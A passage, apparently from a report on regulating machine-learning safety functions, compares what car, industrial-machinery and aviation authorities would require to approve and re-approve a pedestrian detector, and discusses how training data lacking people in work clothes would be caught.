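| Who decides | National approval authority | Notified body | EASA |
| What the company must show | Track tests, a warning to the driver, and safe behaviour when parts fail | A risk assessment, test results and the limits of the model; from August 2028, probably also how it managed its data | Representative data, verified performance in stated conditions, and output that pilots can understand |
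| First obstacle | SMIRK has no driver interface | Nobody stands by to stop the truck if the detector misses someone | ED-324, the standard for the evidence, is still a draft |
| After retraining | The authority extends the approval | The notified body looks at the new version | The company verifies the new version and documents the change |

The detector's trouble with the road worker would emerge at different stages in different sectors. The pedestrian tests for cars use a dummy of a six-year-old child, so a car could pass them and still miss people in work clothes. A large share of the people on foot around airliners and factory trucks wear such clothes. A developer who had to show that the training data represents those surroundings would discover before the first test that it includes nobody in work clothes.
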